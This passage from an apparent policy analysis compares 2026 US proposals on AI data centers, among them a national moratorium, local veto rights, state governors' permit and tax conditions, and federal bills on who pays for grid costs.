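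Congress would do better to regulate developers, which it could do by barring companies from building large data centers without written consent from the host municipality. The Clean Water Act gives states a similar power. Federal agencies generally can't license a project that may discharge into a state's waters until the state certifies the project or waives its right to do so. Congress could also offer money to states that respect local refusals, as long as the terms were clear and states had a real choice. Both approaches seem more likely to survive in court, though a state might respond by ordering its towns to consent, and judges would then have to decide whether the towns had to obey.

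It would be much easier to stop the federal government from overriding towns, because Congress can limit federal power without giving orders to any state. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, recommends in *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* that Congress reject federal preemption and make clear that the president cannot use emergency powers to set aside local zoning.

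Pennsylvania shows why Khanna worries about the states. Municipalities there hold most of the zoning power, but three bills in committee in April could have moved decisions about data centers to the state, according to Development Docket (2026), which summarized reporting by Inside Climate News. Many Pennsylvania towns also have weak data center ordinances or none. In Springdale, near Pittsburgh, elected officials said at public meetings that they felt they couldn't say no, Keystone Newsroom reported. This may be partly because the state's courts have long been suspicious of towns that ban a lawful business altogether.

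Rob Bresnahan, a Republican congressman from northeastern Pennsylvania, argued in *Keeping data center decisions local* (2026), in the Pike County Courier, that large developers use expensive lawsuits to make towns back down. His Local Control Protection Act would restrict those suits. It would also deny federal tax incentives to developers that don't file a binding community benefit agreement, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026). Protection from lawsuits could help a township with a small budget more than a declaration that it has the right to refuse.

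### Local control and statewide pauses

Khanna told the audience in Philadelphia that his plan would let every community say yes or no. But if Pennsylvania paused construction statewide, a town that had negotiated good terms with a developer would have to wait, much as it would under Ocasio-Cortez's bill. The resolution stops a state from overruling a local refusal but not a local approval, so in practice a developer would need both the state and the community to agree.

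Khanna can reasonably answer that the pause is temporary and serves local control. Under the resolution, it would end once the state had given communities a real say. Without a pause, developers could finish many projects before the new rules were in place. Hochul's order in New York is similar, but it has a one-year limit, while his pause has only conditions. Those conditions could take a long time to meet. Pennsylvania's legislators went home in the summer without ending the tax breaks for data centers, although ending them had wide support.

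States can already adopt pauses, as New York did, and no single town can adopt one for a whole state. This right would therefore change little unless it also stopped the federal government from overriding a state's pause. The right seems like a late addition, and the Inquirer reported that Khanna added new ideas to the plan after his tour.

### One data center under both plans

Suppose a developer wants to build a 200 MW AI data center on 300 acres outside a small Pennsylvania town. The nearest house is 1,800 feet away, and the town council would approve the project on good terms.

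Under the national moratorium, the council's view wouldn't matter at first. The developer couldn't start building, and would have to stop if crews had already poured the foundations. The developer also couldn't move the project to Ohio. The town could decide only after Congress had met all the bill's conditions, including those on AI products and jobs, and had expressly ended the moratorium.

Suppose Congress had turned Khanna's resolution into law and Pennsylvania had not adopted a pause. The town could reject the project because of the house at 1,800 feet or for any other reason. If the town was still interested, it would receive the independent report and the water provider's finding, negotiate a benefit agreement and vote. Construction could begin as soon as the developer had its permits and a supply of power. If the council refused, the state could not override the decision, and the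 developer would try the next county or the next state.

The moratorium is the better plan for someone who mainly wants to slow AI. Local refusals would mostly move data centers around, because a developer needs only one willing town with enough land and power. Refusals could slow the industry only if enough places refused, which is possible. In a July poll by Quinnipiac University, 74 percent of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data center in their community.

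Khanna's plan is better for someone who mainly wants to protect residents from noise or a bad deal, because it deals with those complaints directly and doesn't make residents wait for a law on AI. It is weaker on electricity bills because utilities spread many of their costs over a large territory. A town could refuse a data center and still help pay for power lines that serve one in the next county.

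The right to refuse also has more support among Republicans. Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania who strongly promotes data centers, said that if a community chose not to have one, "that's their choice". *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers*, in The New Republic, supports a halt but warns that presenting it in partisan terms could break up the local coalitions that have been winning. The two congressional plans overlap, since Ocasio-Cortez's bill would give communities a similar right after the halt ended. Chris Rabb, a Democratic House candidate who appeared with Khanna in Philadelphia, supported a federal moratorium.

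### Where refused projects would go

Local vetoes could push data centers toward places that are poorer or less able to bargain. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening, but it is plausible because local governments differ so much in what they can do. In November, Loudoun County in Virginia, which is very rich and has long experience with data centers, paused approvals for 12 months (Cornfield, *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, 2026). San José, which Khanna praised for reaching an agreement on data centers, considered pausing approvals for a few weeks while it finished new rules (KQED, *San José Could Pause Data Center Approvals Until New Rules Take Effect*, 2026). A township with a part-time council and no data center ordinance would find either step much harder.

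The best argument for a national halt over local vetoes is that a halt would apply everywhere at once, so a wealthy county's refusal couldn't push a data center into a poor one. In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute argues that a halt would also give states and local governments time to write rules. But the institute recommends a "time-bound" moratorium, while the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has no end date.

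The objection has limits, because some poor towns want the tax revenue and would resent being denied it for their own protection. The right to refuse would also help them bargain, because a developer has little reason to offer much to a town that can't turn it down. Such towns often lack expertise, however. A bipartisan bill from Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, would provide independent technical advisers with support from the Energy Department. He said in *New Bipartisan Bill Will Empower Communities Facing Data Center Development* (2026) that small towns facing the largest companies would otherwise "get steamrolled".

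Advisers would not stop towns from competing to offer the easiest terms. Khanna's resolution covers clean energy, noise limits and benefit agreements, but it mostly lets communities decide whether to require them, so a town desperate for investment could waive them. Dingell's permits would set some terms nationally, including who pays for power and what wages construction workers earn. Those minimum standards would make a local veto less likely to send the worst projects to the towns with the least power to improve them.

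## Conditions instead of a pause: Shapiro, Pritzker, Moore and the Senate hopefuls

Most of the other Democrats who may run in 2028 would let companies keep building data centers if they meet certain conditions. Governor Andy Beshear of Kentucky, another possible candidate, summarized those conditions in Axios' *Top '28 Dems retreat on AI*, telling developers to "pay for 100% of your power," pay a fair share of taxes and "be embraced by the community."

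The best argument for setting conditions is that most local complaints concern how companies build data centers and who pays for them. If a developer supplies its own power, limits its water use and wins the town's consent, the neighbors avoid much of the harm and the town still gets tax revenue and construction work. A pause would also have to end in rules, so its supporters will eventually need conditions too. When Axios asked Rahm Emanuel about Sanders's call to halt AI, he replied, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He wanted permitting reform and a requirement that the largest technology companies pay for energy upgrades.

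Governors can also impose conditions without waiting for Congress. But many of the terms they call requirements are attached to a tax break or a faster permit, so they bind only the developers who want those benefits.

### Shapiro's first standards

Josh Shapiro was at first enthusiastic about data centers. On June 9, 2025, he and Amazon announced that the company would spend $20 billion on two data center campuses, the largest private investment in Pennsylvania's history. He declared the state "all in on AI", according to the timeline in City & State Pennsylvania's *Gov. Josh Shapiro’s new data center standards reflect new reality* (2026). A month later he spoke at an AI summit in Pittsburgh that Senator McCormick had organized and Trump attended. Joanna Doven, who runs a group promoting AI in the city, explained the appeal in *Huge AI data centers are turning local elections into fights*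 (Goldman, 2025). She said Pennsylvania had not been a high-growth state and would lose the jobs to Ohio if it waited for a perfect scenario.

Shapiro was more guarded in his budget address of February 3, 2026. He offered faster permits and tax credits to developers who brought their own power, dealt openly with communities, hired local workers and protected water. The details followed on May 27 in *The Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*. (Two bills in Congress also have GRID in their names, but they have nothing to do with Pennsylvania's standards.)

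The standards are most demanding on power. A developer must pay for enough new generating capacity, in the same part of the regional grid, to cover its demand as that demand grows. From 2027, 10 percent of that capacity must come from "clean firm" sources such as nuclear plants, rising to 32 percent in 2035. The rest could come from new gas plants. The developer must also pay every grid cost that would not exist without its project.

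The other terms are easier to meet. A developer must invest at least $250 million, which is little for a hyperscale center, and create 200 construction jobs and 50 permanent ones that pay at least 125 percent of the state's average wage. It must also discuss a community benefit agreement with the host municipality in good faith, but doesn't have to reach one. The governor's announcement, *Governor Shapiro Releases Full Governor’s Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*, made this requirement sound stronger by saying that developers must "enter into" such agreements.

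In May the standards were voluntary, and developers that met them could get help with their permits. Shapiro asked the legislature to limit the state's sales tax exemption for data center equipment to projects that met the standards. His office expected the exemption to cost more than $517 million a year by the 2030–31 budget. The Democratic House advanced several bills, but the Republican leaders of the Senate did not act on them.

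### What the August order requires

On August 18 Shapiro stopped waiting for the legislature and signed *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026), which covers data centers with a peak demand above 25 MW. Their developers can choose between two routes to a state environmental permit:

- A developer can sign a consent agreement, a contract with the Department of Environmental Protection that contains the GRID standards and penalties for breaking them. The department then reviews each permit application as it arrives, and issues permits one by one once the project has its local approvals.
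- A developer that won't sign must get its local approvals and any water authorizations before the department even starts its review. The department then issues no permit until it has reviewed every application for the project.

The standards are still voluntary, strictly speaking. *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026), his office's release, opens by saying that the department will review applications only from developers that have made a binding commitment, but the order itself sets out a procedure for those that haven't.

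Meyer (2026) reports in *What Shapiro’s new data center order does — and doesn’t* that the administration thinks developers are very unlikely to build that way. A large project would have trouble getting all its permits at once, and it would lose the sales tax exemption, which the order also limits to developers that meet the standards. Pennsylvania's sales tax is 6 percent, so the exemption saves a developer $60 million on every $1 billion of equipment, and it applies again when the operator replaces its chips. The incentive is strong, but a rich company in a hurry might still give it up if new power plants would cost more or take too long.

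The tax condition may also be the order's weakest legal point. The legislature created the exemption, and in May Shapiro asked it to add the condition by law. In August he told the Department of Revenue to add the same condition through its program guidelines, citing a section of the tax code on forms and procedures. A developer that met every test in the law but lost the exemption could argue that the governor had rewritten the law by himself. Asked whether he had the authority, Shapiro said, "Without question." Under the order, if a court strikes down one part, the rest remains in effect.

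The rule on local approval is firmer because it applies on both routes. Previously a developer could get a state permit and start moving earth before the township had approved the zoning, which the order no longer allows. David Sanko, who heads the state association of township supervisors, told Meyer that officials can feel pressure to approve a project when work has already begun. The order also bars state agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers and removes all data centers from the state's fast-track permit program.

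However, the order doesn't give townships new grounds for refusing a project or protect them from lawsuits. Shapiro singled out Archbald, a small borough where developers want to build about 50 server warehouses on six campuses. Levy (2026) reported in *From Pennsylvania to Ohio to Texas, the governors’ races* that one developer had sued and another had asked for six of the seven council members to be disqualified from the decision. A developer that won such a case could then take its local approval to the state.

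On electricity bills, the order can do less than the announcement suggested. A developer can promise in its agreement to pay for all its power and grid costs, but utilities can charge only the rates regulators approve. The governor doesn't control the state's Public Utility Commission, so the order directs his energy counsel to "advocate" for rules that would make data centers pay these costs and lose power first in an emergency. Conduit Street's *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Puts Local Approval First* (2026) noted that the order also doesn't make developers cover the roads and services that host counties must provide.

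Shapiro aimed the order at speculators, who propose data centers without a technology company to use them. Public databases listed more than 100 proposals in Pennsylvania. His office said developers of 58 had talked to the environmental department about permits, 15 had applied for one, and five had every permit needed for a first phase. Those five can go ahead under the old rules. If most of the others were never going to be built, as Shapiro says, the order will reassure towns more than it reduces construction. But frightened residents and aggressive developers are part of the problem, even where nothing gets built.

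The state's building trades unions praised the order, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, called it "a strong start". The Data Center Coalition had complained in May that the standards would create a complicated framework and make development harder.

### Pritzker and the Illinois tax break

JB Pritzker proposed a simpler measure in his State of the State speech in February 2026, a two-year suspension of tax breaks for data centers. He had signed the tax breaks in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, and Chicago became one of the country's biggest data center hubs.

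The Illinois legislature ended its spring session with the data center tax incentives intact, according to NRDC's *Lawmakers Fail to Pass POWER Act While Continuing Big Tech Tax Incentives*. Lawmakers also failed to pass the POWER Act, which would have stopped technology companies from shifting their energy and grid costs onto households. On June 5 Pritzker, acting on his own, paused the tax exemptions for new data center proposals while lawmakers negotiated a broader agreement, as Tamborrino, Marshall and colleagues (2026) reported in *Democratic governors chafe as calls grow louder to reject data centers*.

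Pritzker halted new tax breaks for the industry, so projects that already had an exemption presumably kept it, although Axios later wrote that he had "revoked" the breaks. His pause also sets no standards for power, water or local consent. A company willing to pay the sales tax can still build in Illinois.

Its value is the leverage it gives Pritzker. The companies and many construction workers who build for them want the exemption back, and they can get it by accepting a law with tougher standards. Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium uses the same kind of pressure, but Pritzker is withholding a subsidy instead of the right to build, and he is asking for rules on data centers instead of a settlement on AI. Even this milder step divided his party's allies. Tamborrino and colleagues found organized labor and environmental groups on opposite sides.

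### Moore's turn in Maryland

Wes Moore signed a law in 2024 that removed obstacles to building data centers in Maryland. He later vetoed a bill that would have made the state study their effects. In December 2025 lawmakers voted overwhelmingly to override that veto, along with two others on climate and energy.

Days later, on December 19, Moore signed an energy executive order that focused on simplifying state procedures to attract new power plants, according to Condon (2025), in *Moore signs energy executive order, aiming to attract power developers to Maryland*. The Banner noted that the order seemed to overlap with the bills he had vetoed, including the data center study. In January 2026, he joined other governors at the White House to sign a statement of principles addressed to PJM Interconnection, which runs the electricity grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C. One principle was that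 data centers should pay for the power plants they need. The statement put pressure on PJM but could not bind it.

In his State of the State address in February, Moore announced guidelines that data centers would have to follow to win his support. Some environmentalists still thought he was too friendly to the industry. In July Food & Water Watch's *Governor Wes Moore’s 6 Worst Moves on Climate* (2026) said he had failed "especially on data centers". In August Moore told county officials that taxpayers should not pay for infrastructure that large energy users need, and that local governments should have the final say on projects.

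Pennsylvania's order changes what a developer must do to get a permit. Moore's guidelines work as a condition of his support, and his speech to the counties was a promise. The promise has some value, because a state can overrule its counties and several in Maryland have already adopted pauses or bans, but a law would protect counties better.

### Booker, Van Hollen and Kelly

In Axios' August survey, Cory Booker and Chris Van Hollen cited a bill that appears to be the *Power for the People Act of 2026*, which Van Hollen introduced with Booker and six other Democrats. Van Hollen told Axios that Americans should not have to "subsidize the data centers being built by the richest corporations on the planet".

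A fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, sets out the main provisions. FERC, the federal energy regulator, would have to write a rule making data centers pay for the local transmission upgrades they require. Grid operators would have to create a separate connection queue for data centers. Projects that brought their own power plants and batteries, reduced pollution and created good jobs would move ahead of others.

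The queue could be more effective than it sounds, because a developer may wait years for a connection while its rivals are already running. But a place in line is only an incentive to bring new power. The bill is weaker on utility rates. It tells states to "consider" separate rates for large data centers, according to W.Media's *Power of the People Act*, but a state could decide not to adopt them.

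Mark Kelly's position is that communities shouldn't get data centers they don't want. This goes further than a cost bill, under which a developer could still build where most residents objected if it paid all its costs. But in a one-sentence statement, Kelly's spokesperson didn't specify who speaks for a community or what would happen if a state overruled it. If Kelly wanted to turn his position into federal law, he would face the same constitutional problems as Khanna.

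Chris Murphy's office answered the survey with an essay about a trip to Silicon Valley. In it he dismissed talk of ethical AI as "whitewash", which shows that he distrusts the companies but not what he would do about their data centers.

### Three federal bills on who pays

Three other bills in Congress in 2026 dealt with the costs of data centers. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the Ratepayer Protection Act came from Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the Senate energy committee, wrote the GRID Savings Act, which his committee staff summarized in the *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), or GRID Act.

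| Bill | Size covered | What it would do | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | 100 MW or more | Make state regulators consider charging large customers the full cost of upgrades that serve them | States, by declining |
| GRID Savings Act | 150 MW or more | Make FERC write a national rule on what large customers pay to connect | FERC, in the wording of the rule |
| GRID Act | 20 MW or more | Keep new data centers off the grid and remove existing ones within 10 years | The Energy Department, by certifying existing centers too easily |

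The Ratepayer Protection Act got furthest. It passed its House committee 52–0 in July and the full House 417–3 in September. On September 17 Heinrich blocked an attempt by Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, to pass it in the Senate without a recorded vote. On September 30 it won 57 votes, three short of the 60 it needed to advance, as reported in Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Four Democrats voted for it: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. The rest of the caucus, including Booker, Van Hollen, Kelly and Murphy, voted against it.

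Their stated reason was that the bill was voluntary. It would have given states a year to start considering a standard and two years to finish, and then let them reject it. Schumer called it "toothless" and said Democrats wanted to make data centers cover their costs "by law". Congress used the same method in 2005, when it told states to consider net metering, which credits households for the solar power they send to the grid, but let them decide whether to adopt it. Such a law can put an idea on every regulator's agenda, but states can already adopt a standard for data centers without one.

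Husted replied that the bill was the only available way to lower electricity prices. That overstated its effect, since a state that adopted the standard would at best prevent some future increases. Republicans had a better argument in the House vote, where almost every Democrat had supported the bill. A weak law also would not have prevented Congress from passing a stronger one later. Schumer's objection is also hard to reconcile with Van Hollen's bill, which would likewise have states only "consider" new rates, although its rules for FERC are mandatory.

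Politics probably played a part too. Husted was running against Sherrod Brown, a former Democratic senator, and data centers were a central issue in the race. *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Punchbowl News, which wrote that Democrats had to choose between blocking a popular proposal and giving Husted a win. The Democrats denied that this influenced them, but senators who thought the bill was useless had little reason to help an opponent by passing it.

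Heinrich's GRID Savings Act is the version Democrats are most likely to pursue. He said before the election that it would be a top priority if he became chairman, according to E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* (2026). Democrats have since won the Senate. The bill would give FERC authority over the connection of very large customers to the grid. These customers would pay certain connection costs directly and pay up front for upgrades to the wider network. They would also have to post financial security so that other customers would not have to cover the costs if a project failed.

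The bill has two possible gaps. The 150 MW threshold applies to each point of connection, so a campus with two separate 140 MW connections might not be covered unless FERC wrote the rule to prevent that. The bill also follows the rules for new power plants, and in some regions a plant that pays up front for network upgrades is later repaid in credits. Paying up front would then protect other customers if a project failed, but they might still bear the cost of the upgrades if it succeeded. The bill's cost provisions also don't cover new power plants, while Shapiro's standards do.

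The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would avoid dividing costs by separating data centers from the grid. Starting 180 days after enactment, a new data center would need its own source for all its electricity, including backup power. Existing centers could stay connected for up to ten years if the Energy Department certified every year that they did not raise other customers' rates. A center that did raise them could still qualify by paying credits to offset the increase.

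The bill's minimum penalty of $1 million a day would be ruinous for a small data center but possibly tolerable for a huge one. A 20 MW center uses at most 480 megawatt-hours a day, so the penalty would add more than $2,000 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. For a 1,000 MW center, it would add about $42, which is within the range of ordinary wholesale power prices. The government could seek more than the minimum, and would need to do so to deter the largest centers.

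Leaving the grid would protect households from paying for data centers' lines, but many developers would probably burn gas on site, close to the people who already object to their generators. They would still compete with everyone else for that gas. Data centers outside the grid also couldn't share spare power with it or help pay for existing lines. Van Hollen's bill would instead keep data centers connected and charge them more. Blumenthal has put his name to both approaches, so he seems more committed to protecting households from these costs than to either method.

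### Were these election-year reversals?

When Axios reported the three governors' retreat in February, it noted that all of them faced reelection in 2026. By August it was calling Shapiro's and Pritzker's changes "stark reversals". Stacy Garrity, Shapiro's Republican opponent, said he had "lit the fuse on the chaos" in Pennsylvania's towns. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disliked Shapiro's new position more than the old one, calling the August order "business-bashing" in Axios' *The stakes of Josh Shapiro's data center pivot*.

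Shapiro said in February that his position was "not really a switch" and that he was formalizing what the state already expected of developers. He has a point about 2026, because the four principles in his budget address are still the core of the August order. But the order withdrew the fast permits he had offered to compliant developers in May. His tone has also changed a lot since June 2025, when he promised "a united front" to win "the battle of AI supremacy".

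A poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centers, up 12 points in four months, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development*. Among Republican governors, Greg Abbott of Texas, who had recruited a $40 billion investment from Google, promised to end his state's tax break for data centers, and Mike DeWine of Ohio paused his state's.

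The governors may have reversed their positions because of polls, not because they had learned anything new. Pritzker has the best claim that the facts changed, since nobody in 2019 was planning AI data centers on today's scale. Shapiro's case is mixed because his 2024 legal action against PJM over electricity prices shows that he was worried about bills well before the backlash, but also that he knew about the problem when he welcomed Amazon. By February, 68 percent of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data center in their community, but he kept offering developers fast permits until August.

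Moore has the hardest time making this defense because he vetoed a study of how data centers were affecting Maryland. His office could fairly say that bills had become urgent, with residential energy rates up 44 percent since 2020. But that increase had built up over years, and legislators were asking for the study before he changed his tone.

A politician who responds to voters before an election may still produce good policy, but that policy may disappear when the pressure does. Shapiro or a successor could rescind the August order with a signature, although developers that had signed consent agreements would still be bound by them. Pritzker's pause could end in a strong law or a quiet return of the tax break, depending on what Illinois legislators agree to.

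## The case for continuing to build

Until early 2026, many Democratic governors welcomed new data centers. Axios reported in February that the projects had promised jobs, pleased building trades unions and Silicon Valley executives, and helped the country compete with China. Politicians in both parties also reasoned that if companies were going to build the centers anyway, their constituents might as well get the work.

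That last argument makes sense for a governor deciding whether to refuse a project that Ohio would take. It fails against a national halt, because then Ohio couldn't take the project either. Anyone who opposes Ocasio-Cortez's bill has to argue that the country gains from building data centers.

### Union construction work

Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan, another possible candidate, made the jobs argument in October 2025 when she announced a multibillion-dollar data center project for OpenAI. According to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028*, she called it "the largest economic project in Michigan history". She expected 2,500 union construction jobs, more than 450 permanent jobs on site and 1,500 more in the community.

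Those forecasts come from a governor promoting a project, but they explain why the construction unions care so much. The project would create more than five construction jobs for every permanent one on site. The construction jobs end when the building is finished, so the workers then need another project. Even if a one-year pause delayed projects without cancelling any, an electrician could lose a year's work.

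The boom has been very good for these unions. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) reports that national union leaders say their membership is growing faster than they have ever seen. Locals are rushing to recruit apprentices and expand training centers, and technology companies are putting millions of dollars into training. In return, the companies get effective advocates. Union members often go to packed council meetings to answer residents' complaints, which executives rarely do.

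Brent Booker, president of the Laborers' International Union of North America, told Axios that "data centers are coming" and that the country should plan for them responsibly. He wanted union members to build them and the energy supply of the affected communities to expand at the same time. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, set similar terms in its June 2026 agenda. According to the rural news site Barn Raiser, it demanded data centers "built by and run on union labor" that pay their fair share of costs and taxes, with rules on water and power use.

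These terms are close to Shapiro's, and some of them are in the moratorium bill, which would require union jobs at any center built after the halt. But those jobs couldn't start until Congress agreed how to regulate AI, and union members with mortgages need work in the meantime.

Other unions worry more about how AI will affect their members' jobs. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, want a human operator in every self-driving truck. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labor federation, praised Khanna's plan for a public jobs program as more "worker- and job-centered" than an executive order on AI from Governor Newsom. A Democrat who promises to keep building data centers will please construction unions but may not win over unions whose members fear being replaced by AI.

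### Revenue and investment

Data centers also bring in sales and property taxes, although many states have given up much of the sales tax to attract them. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned after the midterms that communities under a moratorium could miss out on tax revenue or payments from technology companies. He added in KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* that data centers encourage investment in domestic manufacturing.

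Nationally, this argument rests on the size of the companies' spending, much of which a halt would stop at once. Stock prices now depend on that spending too. Two days after the election, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell to 11 percent below its record high, as investors worried that higher borrowing costs would slow construction.

GovTech's *Newsom Faces New Data Center Test as Backlash Builds* points out that California collects more tax when a rising market makes its residents money on shares. But the state gets that money wherever the data centers are built, so it is a reason for Californians to oppose a national halt, not for a California town to accept a data center. Both sides can cite the falling Nasdaq. Stopping construction suddenly would be expensive, but an economy that depends this heavily on one kind of building is vulnerable even if no politician intervenes.

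### Emanuel's question about energy

Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago and chief of staff to President Barack Obama, objects to a pause mainly because it doesn't produce electricity. He told Axios that Sanders's proposal was "talking around a problem instead of trying to solve it". He said a pause might be fine, but the real question was whether the country would use the time to plan comprehensively for its energy needs "instead of masking them".

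The Berkeley Lab projection partly supports him. If data centers account for a third of the growth in electricity demand, the other two-thirds would remain even if nobody built another one. If utilities used a pause to delay new lines and power plants, the shortage would outlast the pause. A halt would also drive away the customers who can best afford new plants.

On the other hand, a third of the growth is a lot, and in places like northern Virginia the share is much higher. A pause would give utilities there time to catch up and let regulators decide who pays before the bills arrive. New York is using its pause to write rules, which at least partly answers the question of what comes after a pause. The national bill has a weaker answer, because it would require that new data centers not raise anyone's utility costs but has no plan for supplying more power.

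Emanuel's demand that the largest technology companies pay for energy upgrades is now close to standard among Democrats. He also wants permitting reform, which is harder because it usually means shortening the reviews that a power plant or transmission line must pass, and neighbors often get to object during those reviews. In September the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a plan that could make it harder for the public to learn about and comment on AI data centers, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *EPA proposal would make it harder for public to comment* (2026). A Democrat who wants faster permits will have to explain how their approach differs from the EPA's.

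Emanuel would accept a pause if it led to more power and a fair division of the costs, though he is sometimes grouped with those who oppose one. His position is closer to Shapiro's than to Trump's.

### Trump and "let Data Reign"

Donald Trump makes the same case with almost no conditions. On August 31, 2026, he wrote that a community would not want data centers only if it wanted to end up "backwards and poor". He said communities that wanted to be rich, with jobs and "far lower taxes", should "let Data Reign". He added that China could not be happier with the opposition (ABC News, *'Let Data Reign'*, 2026).

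Earlier that month Trump had criticized Texas, where the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had paused approvals until companies told the state more about their power and water use. Trump told Punchbowl News that the pause was "a mistake" because other communities wanted the projects and the money that came with them, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). He also said he was "not taking positions". If other places do want the projects, a town that refuses one mostly hurts itself, which is a fairly good argument for letting it refuse.

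Trump told his former lawyer Michael Cohen in an interview that data centers were not taking power from the grid because the companies were "making their own power plants" (Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026)). This is wrong, because most planned data center capacity would still draw on the grid.

Other members of the administration have been more careful. Vice President JD Vance, asked about the "let Data Reign" post, said companies had to build power plants along with their data centers and should put power back into the grid. He guessed that "probably 99%" of the backlash came from places where a data center meant higher bills. He gave no source, and residents also complain about water, noise and lost farmland. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said there was "nothing wrong" with the critics and that he wanted to win their "hearts and minds"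 (Combs (2026), in *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics*).

The administration has relied on persuasion and deregulation. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon have signed Trump's voluntary pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their projects need, and in July he invited governors and electricity companies to join, according to ABC News' *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026). In June, EPA head Lee Zeldin announced that the administration would leave environmental requirements for data centers to the states and set no national ones.

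### What Newsom signed

Gavin Newsom did not answer Axios in August, but he had begun acting on data centers almost a year earlier. In October 2025 he vetoed AB 93, a bill to make developers estimate their water use, saying he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements" without understanding how they would affect businesses and consumers (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). At the same time he signed SB 57, which orders state regulators to study, by January 2027, whether data centers shift costs onto other customers, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025).

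At a Center for American Progress conference in May 2026, Newsom accepted that higher electricity bills were a "legit issue". He thought it mattered more that nobody could put the "tech genie" back in its bottle, and said that refusing to build data centers would not slow the technology down. That is reasonable for one governor to believe, since developers can leave California. It is much less convincing as a claim about a national halt, because AI companies need enormous numbers of chips and have to put them somewhere.

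By the summer he was putting more emphasis on costs. He told reporters that it was "absolutely essential and appropriate" for the largest companies to pay their fair share, according to St. John, in *Major data center bills advance in California despite industry pushback*. In late August he took part in a compromise on two bills about data centers' electricity demand, which the law firm Pillsbury (2026) says passed on the last day of the session. On September 21 he signed seven bills, set out by Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*:

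- SB 1168, SB 886 and AB 2383 require the California Public Utilities Commission to set rates that make data centers pay for connecting to the grid and for the upgrades they need. They also contain rules on buying energy, including clean energy.
- AB 2469 stops local governments from approving a new or expanded data center until the developer discloses its projected water use. AB 2619 makes operators report their water sources and consumption, and AB 1577 adds further reporting.
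- SB 887 ends blanket exemptions from environmental review for data centers, but offers a streamlined review to projects that meet state standards for saving water and energy.

None of these laws stops construction, but they put Newsom with the governors who favor conditions. His terms on cost are firmer than those in the federal bill that Senate Democrats called toothless, because California's regulators must set the new rates rather than just consider them. The new rates probably won't apply to city-owned utilities like the one in Santa Clara, a major data center hub, because the commission doesn't set those utilities' rates. SB 887 also shows how permitting reform could work without shutting out the neighbors, because only developers that meet its standards get the faster review.

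LAist's *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) called the signings a pivot from his past vetoes. On water, Newsom accepted much of what he had refused a year earlier. He may have learned more about the effects on business, but the politics had also changed. In a July poll by the Public Policy Institute of California, nearly three-quarters of Californians opposed an AI data center in their community. Dan Schnur, who teaches political science at Berkeley and the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times before the signings that Newsom knew voters were angrier but also had to consider his longtime technology donors. The seven laws give something to both groups. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to carry them out.

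### Buttigieg, Harris and the other quiet candidates

Pete Buttigieg has spoken often about AI. In February, while campaigning for a congressman in New Hampshire, he called for "a new social contract" in response to its rise. In September, an AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and publicly accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Days later, Buttigieg said on NBC that AI "of course" poses a threat to humanity, and he called for federal regulation like that of nuclear energy or aviation (Beeton, 2026, *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*).

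A federal regulator for AI models would not decide whether a county should accept a data center or who should pay for its power lines. Buttigieg could hold these views and support either a moratorium or rapid construction. He isn't a governor, so he hasn't had to sign or veto a bill that would show which he prefers.

Kamala Harris's position is even less clear. She did not answer Axios and doesn't appear to have taken a position on data centers since. Rob Flaherty, a deputy manager of her 2024 campaign, said in February that it was "smart for Democrats to be on the front foot" about anxiety over AI and called data centers a serious part of that anxiety, but he was not speaking for her. The fact that neither Harris nor Buttigieg has endorsed a pause doesn't mean that they support building.

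Whitmer has been much clearer in her support for data centers. Bill Ballenger, a Michigan political analyst, told Planet Detroit (2026) in June that that support and her appearances with Trump had probably ended any presidential hopes. He thought she was willing to lose favor with national Democrats if it helped her get things for Michigan.

Andy Beshear, the Kentucky governor who wants developers to pay for all their power, has a more ambiguous record. He vetoed large tax breaks for data centers in 2021. In 2025, he let similar breaks, which Google and Meta had lobbied for, become law without his signature.

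### Is opposition risky for Democrats?

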